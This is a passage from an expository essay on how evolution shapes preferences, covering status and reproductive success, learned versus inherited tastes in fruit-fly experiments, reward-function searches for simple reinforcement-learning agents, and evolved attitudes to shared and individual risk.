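If her prospects keep improving, the thresholds lag behind, and her average utility stays above 4.5 for as long as the growth lasts. If growth is fast enough that each interval receives one percentage point more of the outcomes than the interval below it, her average utility is about 5.3. This might help explain why many firms raise wages with length of service even when experience adds little to a worker's output. Robson and Robalino cite a 1993 study by Frank and Hutchens, who found such wages among intercity bus drivers, a group with little room to improve.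 They also found them among airline pilots, most of whom had learned to fly in the military, so the airlines had few training costs to recover.

The model may also explain the Easterlin paradox. Within a country, richer people usually report more satisfaction with their lives, but there is less evidence that satisfaction rises as the whole country grows richer. If everyone's thresholds follow the country's incomes, a rich person passes more of them than a poor person, and economic growth raises the thresholds for both. But if each person's thresholds followed only her own experience, people who had always been rich would be no more satisfied than people who had always been poor. The explanation therefore has to assume, as Robson and Robalino suggest, that the choices people face scale with the incomes around them. It also assumes that the utility driving a person's choices is the satisfaction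 she reports, and they are more tentative about this.

A person who expected the satisfaction of greater wealth to fade might see little point in becoming richer. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that natural selection would keep people from expecting this. They start from Schkade and Kahneman's finding that people expect to be happier in California, although Californians are no happier than anyone else. Psychologists call the utility that drives a choice "decision utility" and the utility a person later feels "experienced utility".

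Robson and Samuelson assume that pleasure has an upper and a lower limit, and that people sometimes confuse options whose utilities are close together. To support the first assumption, they cite evidence that the response of neurons in the brain's pleasure centres stops increasing once electrical stimulation passes a certain level. Because the scale is limited, it is best to spread all of it over the options a person currently faces.

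Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman can train for a trade. If she trains, her later choices will give her a fitness between 6 and 8, averaging 7. If she does not, they will give her a fitness between 2 and 4, averaging 3. To choose well later, she needs a utility scale that runs from 0 to 1 over whichever range she is in, so she will feel an average utility of 1/2 either way. If she foresaw this, she would have no reason to train, although training adds 4 to her average fitness. When she decides whether to train, she therefore needs a scale that covers fitness from 2 to 8. On that scale, training has a utility of 5/6 and not training has a utility of 1/6, so she trains expecting to feel 5/6 but later feels an average of 1/2.

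Schkade and Kahneman think such overestimates can lead people to choose wrongly. Robson and Samuelson reply that the choice is the right one for fitness. But if the woman wanted satisfaction, her training led her to expect more of it than she would get, and she can still object to that even though it raised her fitness.

### Wanting rank and wanting what it brings

Von Rueden and Jaeggi define status as relative access to contested resources within a group, particularly other members' deference or admiration. A person can gain it through dominance, which is the ability to harm others, or through prestige, which is the ability to benefit them. People can notice an insult within seconds, although a reputation may take years to build.

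Rayo and Robson cite the neuroscientist David Linden's list of basic pleasures, which includes prestige alongside food and sex. That would make status a primary good. The economist Andrew Postlewaite distinguishes this kind of inborn concern for rank from wanting rank for what it brings, such as a better choice of marriage partner. It is hard to tell from people's behaviour which of the two motivates them. In 1949 James Duesenberry showed that the share of income people spend depends largely on their position in the wealth distribution. Someone near the bottom spends about the same share as a person in that position did twenty years earlier, even if her real income is higher. She may spend so much because falling behind is painful in itself, or because employers and possible partners judge her by what she owns.

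Larry Samuelson argued in 2004 that people might also care about what others consume because it carries information. As Rayo and Robson describe it, other people's consumption has no direct effect on a person's fitness, but it tells her something about conditions she cannot observe. If her neighbours are eating a lot of fish, for example, the river is probably a good place to fish. In Samuelson's model, she misjudges how reliable her own information is compared with theirs, and caring about their consumption helps correct the error.

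Rayo and Robson adapt their model to make a similar point. One forager decides how much to fish, and a second sees his choice before making her own. His choice reflects their ancestors' experience, through his inherited taste, and his own local information, so inheriting a taste for matching him helps her. If the ancestral clue and each forager's local clue are equally reliable, her best choice puts a weight of 2/3 on his choice and 1/3 on her own clue. If the ancestral clue is three times as precise as a local one, the weight on his choice rises to 4/5.

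This explains why people try to keep up with their neighbours better than it explains why they enjoy being ahead of them. The second forager wants to fish as much as her neighbour does, and she dislikes doing more as much as doing less. Someone who wants to be the best fisher in the village must have another motive.

### Men's status and their children

Von Rueden and Jaeggi collected 288 statistical results from 46 studies in 33 nonindustrial societies to find out whether higher-status men reproduce more. They left out industrial societies to limit the effects of contraception, modern medicine and norms that favour small families. The studies measured status by physical strength or size, hunting ability, wealth or political influence. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the average link between status and reproductive success was 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the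 variation in reproductive success between men.

The link between status and reproduction was about as strong among foragers (0.18) as among people who grow crops in garden plots (0.17) and farmers with ploughs or similar technology (0.18), although many anthropologists describe foragers as egalitarian. It was 0.29 among herders, but this figure rests on only 15 results and does not differ reliably from the others. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* reports a similar pattern in 90 populations, where differences in reproduction among people of the same sex varied little with how the population got its food. The paper suggests that norms favouring monogamy may have limited the effect of unequal wealth.

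The strength of the link depended more on how researchers measured reproduction and on whether men could have several wives.

| Measure of a man's reproductive success | Some men have several wives | Monogamy only |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Total births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Success in finding partners | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Fewer deaths among his children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's youth, fertility or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

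Status seems to help men mainly by increasing how many children they father, and much less by keeping those children alive. Von Rueden and Jaeggi caution that fathers cannot prevent many causes of child death, so men may still seek status partly for their families' sake. Von Rueden and Gurven, in *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, studied the two routes to status in one small-scale Amerindian society. Men who were likely to win a fight had more children within marriage than other men their age. Men with more influence in the community also had more children, and fewer of those children died.

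Societies vary widely around this average. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors, from a similar society, did not. According to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*, the link between hunting success or reputation and reproduction is less clear among highly egalitarian foragers such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Batek of Malaysia. Wealth is not essential for reproductive success. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, central African foragers who accumulate few possessions, men with several wives had more living children for their age. Social capital, which the researchers measured partly by men's popularity in gift-giving games, helped explain which men had several wives, but physical quality did not.

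These are correlations, and a man may gain influence because he has many children. The results also don't cover women's status. In non-human primates, von Rueden and Jaeggi found a much stronger link of 0.80 between a male's rank and his mating success. A weak link can still matter over many generations if it is consistent and men inherit some of their desire for status. The evidence suggests that status has helped men to reproduce in many kinds of society, but much less reliably than people's strong interest in it might imply.

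### Whether selection can instil an abstract goal

People interested in whether AI systems will adopt the goals their designers intend have debated online whether natural selection gave humans a reliable desire for status. Those who think it did point out that people plan for decades to gain prestige, often in careers that did not exist when the desire evolved. No fixed set of sights or sounds marks high status, and people seek it even on internet forums where they cannot see each other's faces. By contrast, a man's attraction to a woman's appearance usually persists after he learns that she is infertile. If selection could make people pursue something as abstract as status, our ancestors' lack of a concept of fitness is not a good enough explanation for why people don't desire it.

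Critics doubt that status is a single goal. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner without connecting the two. An inherited wish to be liked could produce both, once he had learned what makes people like him. Critics also suspect that people use the word "status" for whatever others turn out to pursue, which would make the pursuit of status look reliable by definition. And they argue that a desire for fitness could not develop in the same way, because a person's fitness can be seen only after death, whereas the boy can often tell within seconds whether the other children like him.

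The point about hindsight is a good reason to think fitness cannot serve as a reward, because a reward has to arrive in time to influence what a person does next. It is a weaker reason to think people could not want descendants, since people can want things they will never see, such as a good reputation after death, and many live to see their grandchildren. The critics' account of status is still simpler, because it requires people to inherit only a wish to be liked. It also explains why people can enjoy admiration that brings no practical benefit, such as strangers' praise for their skill at a video game.

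### Fewer children in richer societies

During the demographic transition, people had fewer children as they became richer. If they had wanted as many children as possible, and valued food, wealth and status only as means to that end, they should have had more. Earlier generations are a weaker test, because people without reliable contraception could have large families just by wanting sex and caring for the babies that followed.

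The fall in fertility is strong evidence that people do not try to have as many children as they can, but it does not show that they have no desire for children. Many people plan their lives around raising a family, and the utility function in Rayo and Robson's theorem includes offspring as well as tastes for particular actions. Someone with that utility function would want children for their own sake, but she might have two instead of four if a career became more rewarding or children took up more of her time and money.

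A rival explanation is that parents have fewer children in order to invest more in each. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that this trade-off is strongest where children's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth, and that families at the very top may escape it. If parents have two children instead of four, each child must produce twice as many grandchildren to maintain the parents' fitness. This was easier when careful parents could save children who would otherwise have died. Where nearly all children survive, the extra investment has to lead them to have more children as adults, and a long education tends to have the opposite effect. Parents may still invest this way because they want wealth and status for their children, even though neither guarantees more descendants.

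People may also learn from others how many children to want. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, argues that humans may have evolved a system for acquiring many of their preferences from their culture, instead of a single universal set. The paper is mainly about whether we can compare one person's utility with another's. In its model, people learn both a farming method and how intensely to want things from their society's founding myth. Families that farm well have more children, and the young move towards the method and intensity in the myth. Members of the society come to want things with similar intensity, which doesn't affect their success but spreads because they learn it along with useful farming. The model suggests that a preference for small families could spread in a similar way if people learned it along with skills that brought wealth or prestige.

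Unlike the preference in Schulz's model, such a preference directly reduces the number of children who can inherit it. Copying can make up for this. Suppose people who favour small families have two children per couple, those who favour large ones have four, and each group marries only within itself. If a quarter of the children from large families adopt the small-family norm, and nobody switches the other way, the population settles at half of each. If more than half of them adopt it, the large-family norm gradually disappears. Copying could also reduce fertility among people who have not become richer themselves, if they imitate people who have.

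## What is inherited and what is learned when environments change

People can adopt a new norm about family size within a generation, but selection takes many generations to change an inherited taste. Whether someone does better with an inherited preference or a learned one depends on how fast her surroundings change.

### Two time scales of change

The ecologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that change alone doesn't determine whether learning is more useful than a fixed preference, because surroundings can change on one time scale and stay regular on another. According to Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, he concluded that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one.

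The forager's two hillsides fit this description, since they have a 10% chance of swapping places each year. She can learn a lot from last season, but this year's better hillside has only a 51% chance of being the better one in twenty years, so an inherited preference that suited her great-grandmother would be little better than a guess.

Suppose the better hillside yields 10 baskets of berries a season and the other yields 4, and a forager works for 20 seasons. One type of forager inherits a preference for the north hill and never changes. The other type picks a hillside at random in her first season, sees from the yield which was better, and after that goes to whichever was better the season before. The table shows the average number of baskets each type gathers in a lifetime.

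| | The better hillside stays the same for life | Chance picks the better hillside afresh each season |
|---|---|---|
| The north hill is better 90% of the time | Fixed preference 188, learning 197 | Fixed preference 188, learning 176 |
| Each hillside is better half the time | Fixed preference 140, learning 197 | Fixed preference 140, learning 140 |

Learning helps most in the bottom left cell of the table, where ancestry is no guide to which hillside is better but one season's experience is enough to know for life. In the top right, the learner does worse because she leaves the north hill after every unlucky season. In the bottom right, neither inheritance nor learning helps, even though the hillsides change most there.

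In the top left case, the north hill was better for 90% of the forager's ancestors, but she still does better by learning, because finding out takes only one season. A fixed preference does better only if the north hill is better in more than 97.5% of lifetimes. That threshold falls to about 89% if the brain tissue needed for learning uses up half a basket of food each season.

She could also inherit a preference that experience can override. A forager who starts on the north hill and leaves if it disappoints her gathers about 199 baskets in the top left, more than either of the others.

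A real forager can also inherit a liking for sweet fruit and learn where it grows. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019), in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, call this kind of arrangement a division of labour between evolution and development.

### Breeding flies that learn

Stephens's argument is hard to test by comparing species. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that such comparisons depend on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using fruit flies, which breed within weeks, and controlling the conditions each generation faces.

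*Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002) showed that selection can improve how well flies learn. Mery and Kawecki gave flies a choice of places to lay eggs, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. Several hours after the quinine was gone, some flies still avoided the place where it had been, and Mery and Kawecki designed the experiment so that these flies would leave more offspring. The experiment ran for 51 generations, and the flies learned markedly better from about the 15th onward.

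Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested whether the pattern of change affects the evolution of learning. Over 30 generations, they varied how predictable the best choice was and how reliably a fly's own experience pointed to it. These are close to the two dimensions of the table above. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, so the amount of change alone doesn't determine whether learning will evolve.

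In another fly experiment, reported in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) found that flies evolved better learning even when the same choice was best in every generation. Stephens's argument instead favours a fixed preference in that case. One possible reason for the result is that a fixed preference takes time to evolve. Until it does, a fly that learns will choose correctly more often than one that chooses at random. The table leaves out this stage because it compares only strategies that have already evolved.

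### Lessons that are easier to learn

Animals learn some associations more readily than others. *Origins of Knowledge* describes the classic case of rats, which easily connect a taste with sickness, or a sight or sound with an electric shock. Psychologists call this prepared learning and have long suspected that animals most readily learn the associations that were reliable for their ancestors. Until recently nobody had tested this directly, and Aimee Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis (2014) that earlier explanations were nothing more than hindsight.

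Selection might make an animal worse at learning some things, because learning them can lead to worse choices. Suppose an odour correctly indicates the better place to lay eggs 90% of the time, and a colour does so only half the time. A fly that learns equally well from both, and chooses at random when they conflict, will be right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for a fly that learns only from the odour. Learning about colour harms the fly here even if it takes no effort.

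In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) paired quinine with colours or odours and varied how reliable each pairing was across populations of flies. After 40 generations, they tested what the flies could learn. Where odour had been the reliable guide, flies had become more sensitive to pairings of quinine with odour and less sensitive to pairings with colour. Other populations evolved to learn about colour better than odour.

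This is good evidence that selection can adjust what an animal learns according to how reliable its ancestors' experience was, but weaker evidence about human motives. The flies already disliked quinine, and the 2014 experiment changed how easily they connected it with other things, not what they disliked. For the forager, this would be like changing how readily she connects sickness with the last mushroom she ate without changing her dislike of being sick. The 2009 experiment also dealt with unlearned preferences, so it comes closer to inherited tastes, but a preference for one egg-laying site is much simpler than a desire for wealth or status. People can also learn from what their neighbours know, whereas flies have little or no culture.

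The results support part of Vromen's objection to Robson's bandit model. If people resemble the flies in this respect, they inherit both tastes and biases about what to learn. Further work on the flies will have to start again because Dunlap's laboratory, Cognition on the Wing, lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic.

### A grid with food and water

Researchers can vary an animal's wants directly in a computer simulation. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A programmer normally chooses the reward to match the task. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead defined fitness separately from the reward and searched for the reward function that led a learning agent to the highest fitness.

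Their main example is a square grid of 36 locations. Walls with gaps in them divide the grid into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions vary from one simulated life to the next. When the agent eats, it is not hungry for one step. When it drinks, it stops being thirsty, but it then has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Each life lasts 75,000 steps, and fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking adds nothing to fitness by itself.

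The agent uses a method called Q-learning. For each action in each situation, it stores an estimate of all the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After every step, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + 0.99 × best estimate in the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the agent learns. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to explore.

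If only eating brings a reward, the agent struggles to learn to drink. The first time it eats, the estimated value of eating rises. When it later steps onto the food square, the estimated value of that step rises too, and so on back along the path. The estimated value of drinking rises only after this process reaches the water in the opposite corner. An agent that finds thirst unpleasant is rewarded as soon as it drinks.

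Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many of the reward functions led to higher fitness than the best one that depended only on hunger. All of these gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. In the best function this penalty was 0.04, and only penalties close to that value worked well.

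A larger penalty for thirst does harm because it keeps the agent too close to the water. Suppose a trip from the water to the food and back gives the agent four steps without hunger and ten steps of hunger and thirst. If we ignore discounting, the four steps add 4 × 0.51 = 2.04 more reward than staying at the water, and the thirst subtracts 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, so the trip is worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.4, the thirst would subtract 4, and the agent would get more reward by staying at the water and hardly eating. In the simulations, some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer than the best one did, but those agents ate too little.

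Water is an intermediate good for fitness but a primary good for the agent. The agent does not have to learn that thirst is bad, because this is true in every simulated life, but it does have to learn where the water is. Its wants and beliefs are harder to separate than those of a person who follows Savage, because Q-learning stores no probabilities, only estimates that combine how rewarding an outcome is with how likely an action is to lead to it.

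### Playing with empty boxes

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and eat the food on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes contained food.

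An inherited reward for opening boxes would outlast an inherited belief that opening them leads to food. An agent with that belief would start life with a high estimate of the value of opening boxes. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) explains that each empty box would lower this estimate, so the agent might stop opening boxes long before there was anything in them. Empty boxes would not weaken the reward, just as a taste for food would outlast twenty years of plenty.

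How an inherited taste compares with high starting estimates depends on how long good conditions last and how quickly the agent learns. If food appeared after 50 steps instead of 10,000, high starting estimates might last long enough to be useful. An inherited taste is most useful when experience can mislead the agent for a large part of its life.

### How the agent's limitations create the advantage

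Singh and colleagues (2010) also simulated a bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square. It plans ahead with a model that predicts what will happen using only what the bird can observe now, so the bird doesn't keep track of which corridors it has just searched.

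| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions it has not taken recently | 408.7 |

If the bird is rewarded only for eating, it usually gets stuck because its model predicts worms where it found them before. Moving at random works better because it takes the bird elsewhere. In the best reward function the researchers found, novelty had nearly seven times the weight of eating. The bird still needs some reward for eating, because otherwise it would find worms and leave them uneaten.

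Sorg, Singh and Lewis (*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, 2010) asked whether the benefit came from the bird's limitations. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. If the worm was further away than that, none of the plans the bird could consider reached it, so a bird rewarded only for eating wandered at random. The reward for novelty made it search systematically.

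When the bird could not plan at all, it moved randomly under either reward. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, it could always find a route to the worm, and the reward for eating worked perfectly by itself. The extra reward helped only between these extremes. In some cases it helped as much as planning two steps further ahead.

They also compared the bird that could see a worm only on its own square with one that remembered which places it had checked and planned accordingly. The second bird was rewarded only for eating, but it ate about 55% more than the first bird did with the best novelty reward. The novelty reward therefore made up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

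Sorg and colleagues conjecture, without a general proof, that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a separate set of wants. Samuelson and Swinkels proved a similar result in a very different model, in which someone who interpreted every signal correctly needed no taste for eating itself. The experiments by Sorg and colleagues suggest that which taste is useful depends on the mistake it corrects. A bird that plans too few steps ahead needs to like novelty, while a bird that misunderstands part of its surroundings might need to avoid that part.

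In another grid, the bird cannot tell two squares of a dark room apart. If it is rewarded only for eating, it keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. The best reward makes the bird avoid places where its predictions fail, so it takes the longer way around. It then eats about six and a half times as often and comes within 1% of the best possible result.

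### What the searches leave out

The simulations are early results from tiny artificial worlds in which fitness is measured by eating and agents do not reproduce. The researchers also chose the two conditions that the reward functions could respond to. They could find that disliking thirst was useful because thirst was one of those conditions. Natural selection would first have to produce an animal that could detect thirst.

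The searches were also far more thorough than natural selection. Singh and colleagues tested nearly every combination on a list, while selection can only work with the variations that arise. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* reports a method closer to evolution that also finds reward functions that work better than the natural one for the task. It identifies three situations where such a search might be most useful, all of which early humans faced: environments that vary, environments that change over time, and short lives.

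Searching for a good reward function takes resources too. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the earlier results "weak mitigation" because they show only that good reward functions exist, without counting the effort of finding them. An engineer with one computer might do better to put that effort into improving the agent's planning. Under natural selection, most of the search happened in earlier generations, as animals whose tastes served them badly left fewer offspring, so it doesn't reduce the resources a living forager has for learning.

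### How long the link must last

An inherited taste works only if its link to fitness lasts longer than the changes the individual adapts to. A taste for berries can still work when the berries grow on a different hill every few years, as long as eating them continues to help people have children.

The fly experiments give a rough idea of how long selection might take to catch up. Mery and Kawecki saw a marked effect after about 15 generations, which would be nearly 400 years for people, but they designed their experiment to select strongly for learning. Human tastes would probably change more slowly, since most food choices have only a small effect on how many children a person has.

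Suppose a taste needs 40 generations to catch up whenever its link to fitness changes. If the link changes every 400 generations, people will have an outdated taste about 10% of the time. If it changes every 50 generations, the figure is about 80%. In the second case an individual would do better to learn what is good for her, but she still has too few children to learn it from. Some changes may therefore be too fast for selection to track and too hard for one person to detect, though a community with a good memory might notice them.

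A taste can also work in an environment that did not shape it. Sorg and colleagues took the reward function that worked best in the dark room and used it in a grid with a giant fan, which blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model did not account for the wind, but the reward again led it to avoid the place it could not predict. It ate more than twice as often as a bird rewarded only for eating, and 97% as often as one with the best reward function found for the new grid. The reward transferred because both grids, despite their different hazards, exposed the same kind of weakness in the bird.

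An inherited taste that worked in past surroundings may not work in new ones, because selection has little effect on how a taste works in conditions that seldom arise. In the grid with food and water, an agent is thirsty but not hungry only if thirst returns just after it has eaten. This happens after about one meal in ten, and the agent can't control it. The best reward function gave 1.0 in this condition and 0.5 after other meals, for an average of 0.55 per meal. A function that gave −0.35 and 0.65 would have the same average and should lead to nearly the same behaviour. But if thirst no longer prevented the agent from eating, an agent with the first function could stay by the food and eat at every step. With the second, it would learn to stop eating whenever it was thirsty, because a meal would then bring −0.35 and going hungry only −0.05.

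## What preferences for intermediate goods do to expected utility

In the grid with food and water, the best reward function valued a meal differently depending on whether the agent was thirsty. Savage's theory does not allow this, because a consequence must have the same utility in every state. Food, water and shelter are worth more in some states than in others, so creatures that evolved to want them might not choose as his postulates require. For one large class of risks, however, selection favours maximising expected utility, as Savage recommended.

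### Risks that people face separately

Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, set out the standard argument. In each generation, everyone has a random number of offspring, independently of everyone else, and then dies. In a large population, luck averages out, so the population multiplies each generation by the expected number of offspring. People whose choices give them a higher expected number eventually outnumber the rest, however much individual results vary.

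Suppose the choices are about food, and let u(c) be the expected number of offspring of someone who consumes c. A gamble that yields c₁ with probability p and c₂ otherwise leads to p × u(c₁) + (1 − p) × u(c₂) offspring on average. This is the expected utility formula, with food as the consequence. If a woman has on average 0 children when she gets no grain, 1 when she gets one sack and 1.5 when she gets two, then one sack for certain gives her 1 child on average, while an even chance of two sacks or none gives her 0.75. Selection therefore favours taking the certain sack. She is cautious about food even though only the average number of children matters to selection.

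This supports expected utility over intermediate goods, but it doesn't use Savage's derivation of the formula from preferences. In the evolutionary argument, the probabilities are frequencies in the world and the utilities are average numbers of children, so both exist before anyone prefers anything. A farmer who is certain that it will never rain could satisfy all of Savage's postulates and still leave fewer descendants than a neighbour whose beliefs match the weather. But nobody in the model needs to hold beliefs. Robson and Samuelson point out that people could inherit the right choices directly, and u would then be only an observer's way of describing those choices.

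### Risks that everyone shares

A drought or an epidemic affects a whole population at once, so luck no longer averages out within a generation. Suppose people reproduce without partners, as in the models, and inherit one of three ways of life. In the first, each person tosses a coin and has either one child or three. In the second, a single coin toss decides whether all its followers have one child or all have three. The third involves no risk and gives 1.9 children on average in every generation.

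| Way of life | Growth per generation | Descendants of each founder after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coins | 2 | About 1,049,000 |
| A steady 1.9 | 1.9 | About 376,000 |
| One shared coin | √(1 × 3) = 1.73 | About 59,000, if half the tosses are good |

The shared coin does worst because growth compounds. One good generation and one bad one multiply the population by 3, while two generations of 2 multiply it by 4. Averaged over all possible histories, people with the shared coin also have about 1,049,000 descendants each, but that average depends on a few very lucky histories, and only about 13% of histories reach it. For shared risks, selection favours the gamble with the highest expected logarithm of offspring, which makes people more cautious.

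The two coins give any one person the same chances of having one child or three. If her own children are the only consequences that count, expected utility must rank the two gambles equally, so it cannot rank a steady 1.9 children between them, as selection does.

Expected utility can accommodate this ranking if the consequences include how other people do. Robson and Robalino describe a 2001 model by Philip Curry in which the most successful people maximise their own offspring divided by the average offspring of everyone else. Suppose nearly everyone else shares one coin. A person who tosses her own coin has two children on average, which is twice the others' average in a bad generation and two-thirds of it in a good one, so her ratio averages 1.33. A steady 1.9 children gives an average ratio of 1.27, and sharing the others' coin always gives 1. This ranking matches the table. A child adds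 three times as much to her share of the population in a bad generation as in a good one, so even offspring do not have the same value in every state.

The best choice depends on what other people do. If nearly everyone has a steady 1.9, someone who takes the otherwise shared gamble averages 2/1.9 = 1.05, compared with 1 if she does the same as everyone else. A population in which 19% of people take the shared gamble and the rest choose the steady option grows by 1.91 a generation, slightly more than the 1.9 it would get if everyone chose the steady option. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, prove more generally that growth is highest when people differ in how cautious they are about shared risk. In this example, the boldest would give up the gamble only for a steady 2, while the most cautious would accept 1.5. So there may be no single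 attitude to shared risk that is best for everyone to inherit.

### Growth in continuous time

The example assumes that everyone reproduces at the same time and then dies. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, argue that the result changes if births and deaths happen continuously. Suppose the population grows at rate r₁ in good times and r₂ in bad times, and each occurs half the time. After T₁ years of good times and T₂ of bad, the population has multiplied by e^(r₁T₁ + r₂T₂), so its long-run growth rate is the average of r₁ and r₂. The growth rate would be the same if each person's good and bad times came independently of other people's, so the population grows no more slowly when everyone faces them together.

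They make an exception for natural disasters that suddenly kill part of the population. In their model, the best behaviour accepts less risk of such disasters when individuals share the risk than when each faces it independently, and maximising expected utility cannot represent this difference.

Robson and Samuelson reply that part of the disagreement is about how to describe the risk. Multiplying by 1 or by 3 each generation is the same as growing at a rate of 0 or 1.10. The average rate is 0.55, which multiplies the population by 1.73 per generation. So the shared coin does as well as a steady growth rate at its average, but worse than a steady number of children at its average. Both results are correct, but they compare the gamble with different safe alternatives.

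The rest of the disagreement depends on age. Heller and Robson (2021) note that the continuous-time result holds as long as fertility and mortality do not depend on age. But children cannot reproduce for years. Robson and Samuelson show that if fertility is zero before puberty and the same at all ages afterwards, a population grows more slowly when everyone's fertility rises and falls together at random than when fertility stays at its average. The wait for puberty has much the same effect as the gap between generations in the simpler model.

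But age doesn't always make shared risk worse. Robson and Samuelson find conditions under which rare shared changes in fertility speed up growth if they affect young adults and slow it if they affect older ones. They infer that people should seek shared risks to their income when young and avoid them later, which would fit with people moving money out of stocks as they age. In an appendix on age, Robatto and Szentes suggest that shared risk is still neutral in one sense. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect people to dislike shared risk, but that reason depends on the details of human life histories.

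### An experiment with a shared laser

Robson and Robalino think only evidence about real people can settle the question, and they describe an experiment that Robalino ran with Ryan Oprea in 2024. Each participant chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. If the laser missed the stack, she earned a fixed sum for every box. If it hit, she earned nothing. Someone who cared only about average earnings would stack 25 boxes. When participants played alone, they stacked 19.5 on average.

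In one of the shared versions, the participant's choice also set the height of 30 other people's stacks, and a single laser decided the result for all 31. Her own chances were the same as when she played alone, so if she cared only about her own earnings, she should have made the same choice. In fact, participants were slightly more cautious. Oprea and Robalino measured this with the utility function x^r, where x is earnings and a lower r means more caution. When participants played alone, r was 0.738, and in the shared version it was 0.0118 lower. (A stack of 19.5 by itself implies an r of about 0.64, so 0.738 is presumably an average of separate estimates for each person.)

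The fall was statistically significant, and Robson and Robalino compare it to the difference in caution between men and women. But it is small in practice, lowering the best stack by about a fifth of a box for someone whose choices fit the formula.

Participants might have been cautious because they disliked risking other people's money. To rule this out, another version had each participant choose only for herself, although she could see the other 30 stacks and the same laser decided everyone's result. People were again more cautious than when they played alone. In a last version, her stack hung from the ceiling, so she tended to win when the others lost. If people dislike sharing the same luck, they should have taken more risk here. They took slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing the other stacks did not make them more cautious in this version, which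 makes it less likely that participants were merely imitating the others.

These results fit the evolutionary prediction but are weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation. Sharing a risk with 30 strangers has almost no effect on the growth of a large population, so the explanation requires people to apply a rule of thumb that evolved for larger groups. People also have a more ordinary reason to prefer separate risks, since a hunter who comes home with nothing can eat only if somebody else was lucky. Robson and Robalino say that hunter-gatherers such as the Ache share meat partly for this reason. A habit learned from sharing food could make people cautious in the laboratory even if shared risk had never slowed population growth.

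### Why food is worth more in a drought

A person's choices reveal only the products in Savage's formula, each a probability multiplied by a utility. If she highly values a promise of grain in a drought, she may think a drought is likely, or she may expect to need the grain badly. Savage could separate probability from utility only because he assumed that a consequence is worth the same in every state.

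Food does not fit this assumption. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 1/4 chance of drought, and an extra sack of grain is worth 3 to her in a drought and 1 otherwise. She can choose one of two free tickets. One wins a sack if there is a drought, and is worth 1/4 × 3 = 0.75. The other wins a sack if there isn't, and is worth 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. She is indifferent, so an observer who assumes that grain has a constant value will conclude that she thinks the chance of drought is 1/2. Her choices about grain form one of Savage's pseudo-microcosms, since they satisfy his postulates but imply the wrong probability.

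As with Jones's tickets, the observer will still predict her choices about grain correctly, and only a different kind of prize will expose his mistake. If the prize were an axe, which is equally useful in any weather, she would clearly prefer to bet on there being no drought.

Using money as the prize helps only if the price of grain rises in proportion to its value to her. In a drought, each sack is worth three times as much to her. If the price also triples, a coin buys a third as much grain, so its value is the same in both states and her bets imply the true figure of 1/4. But if the price only doubles, the coin is worth one and a half times as much in a drought, and her bets imply a probability of 1/3.

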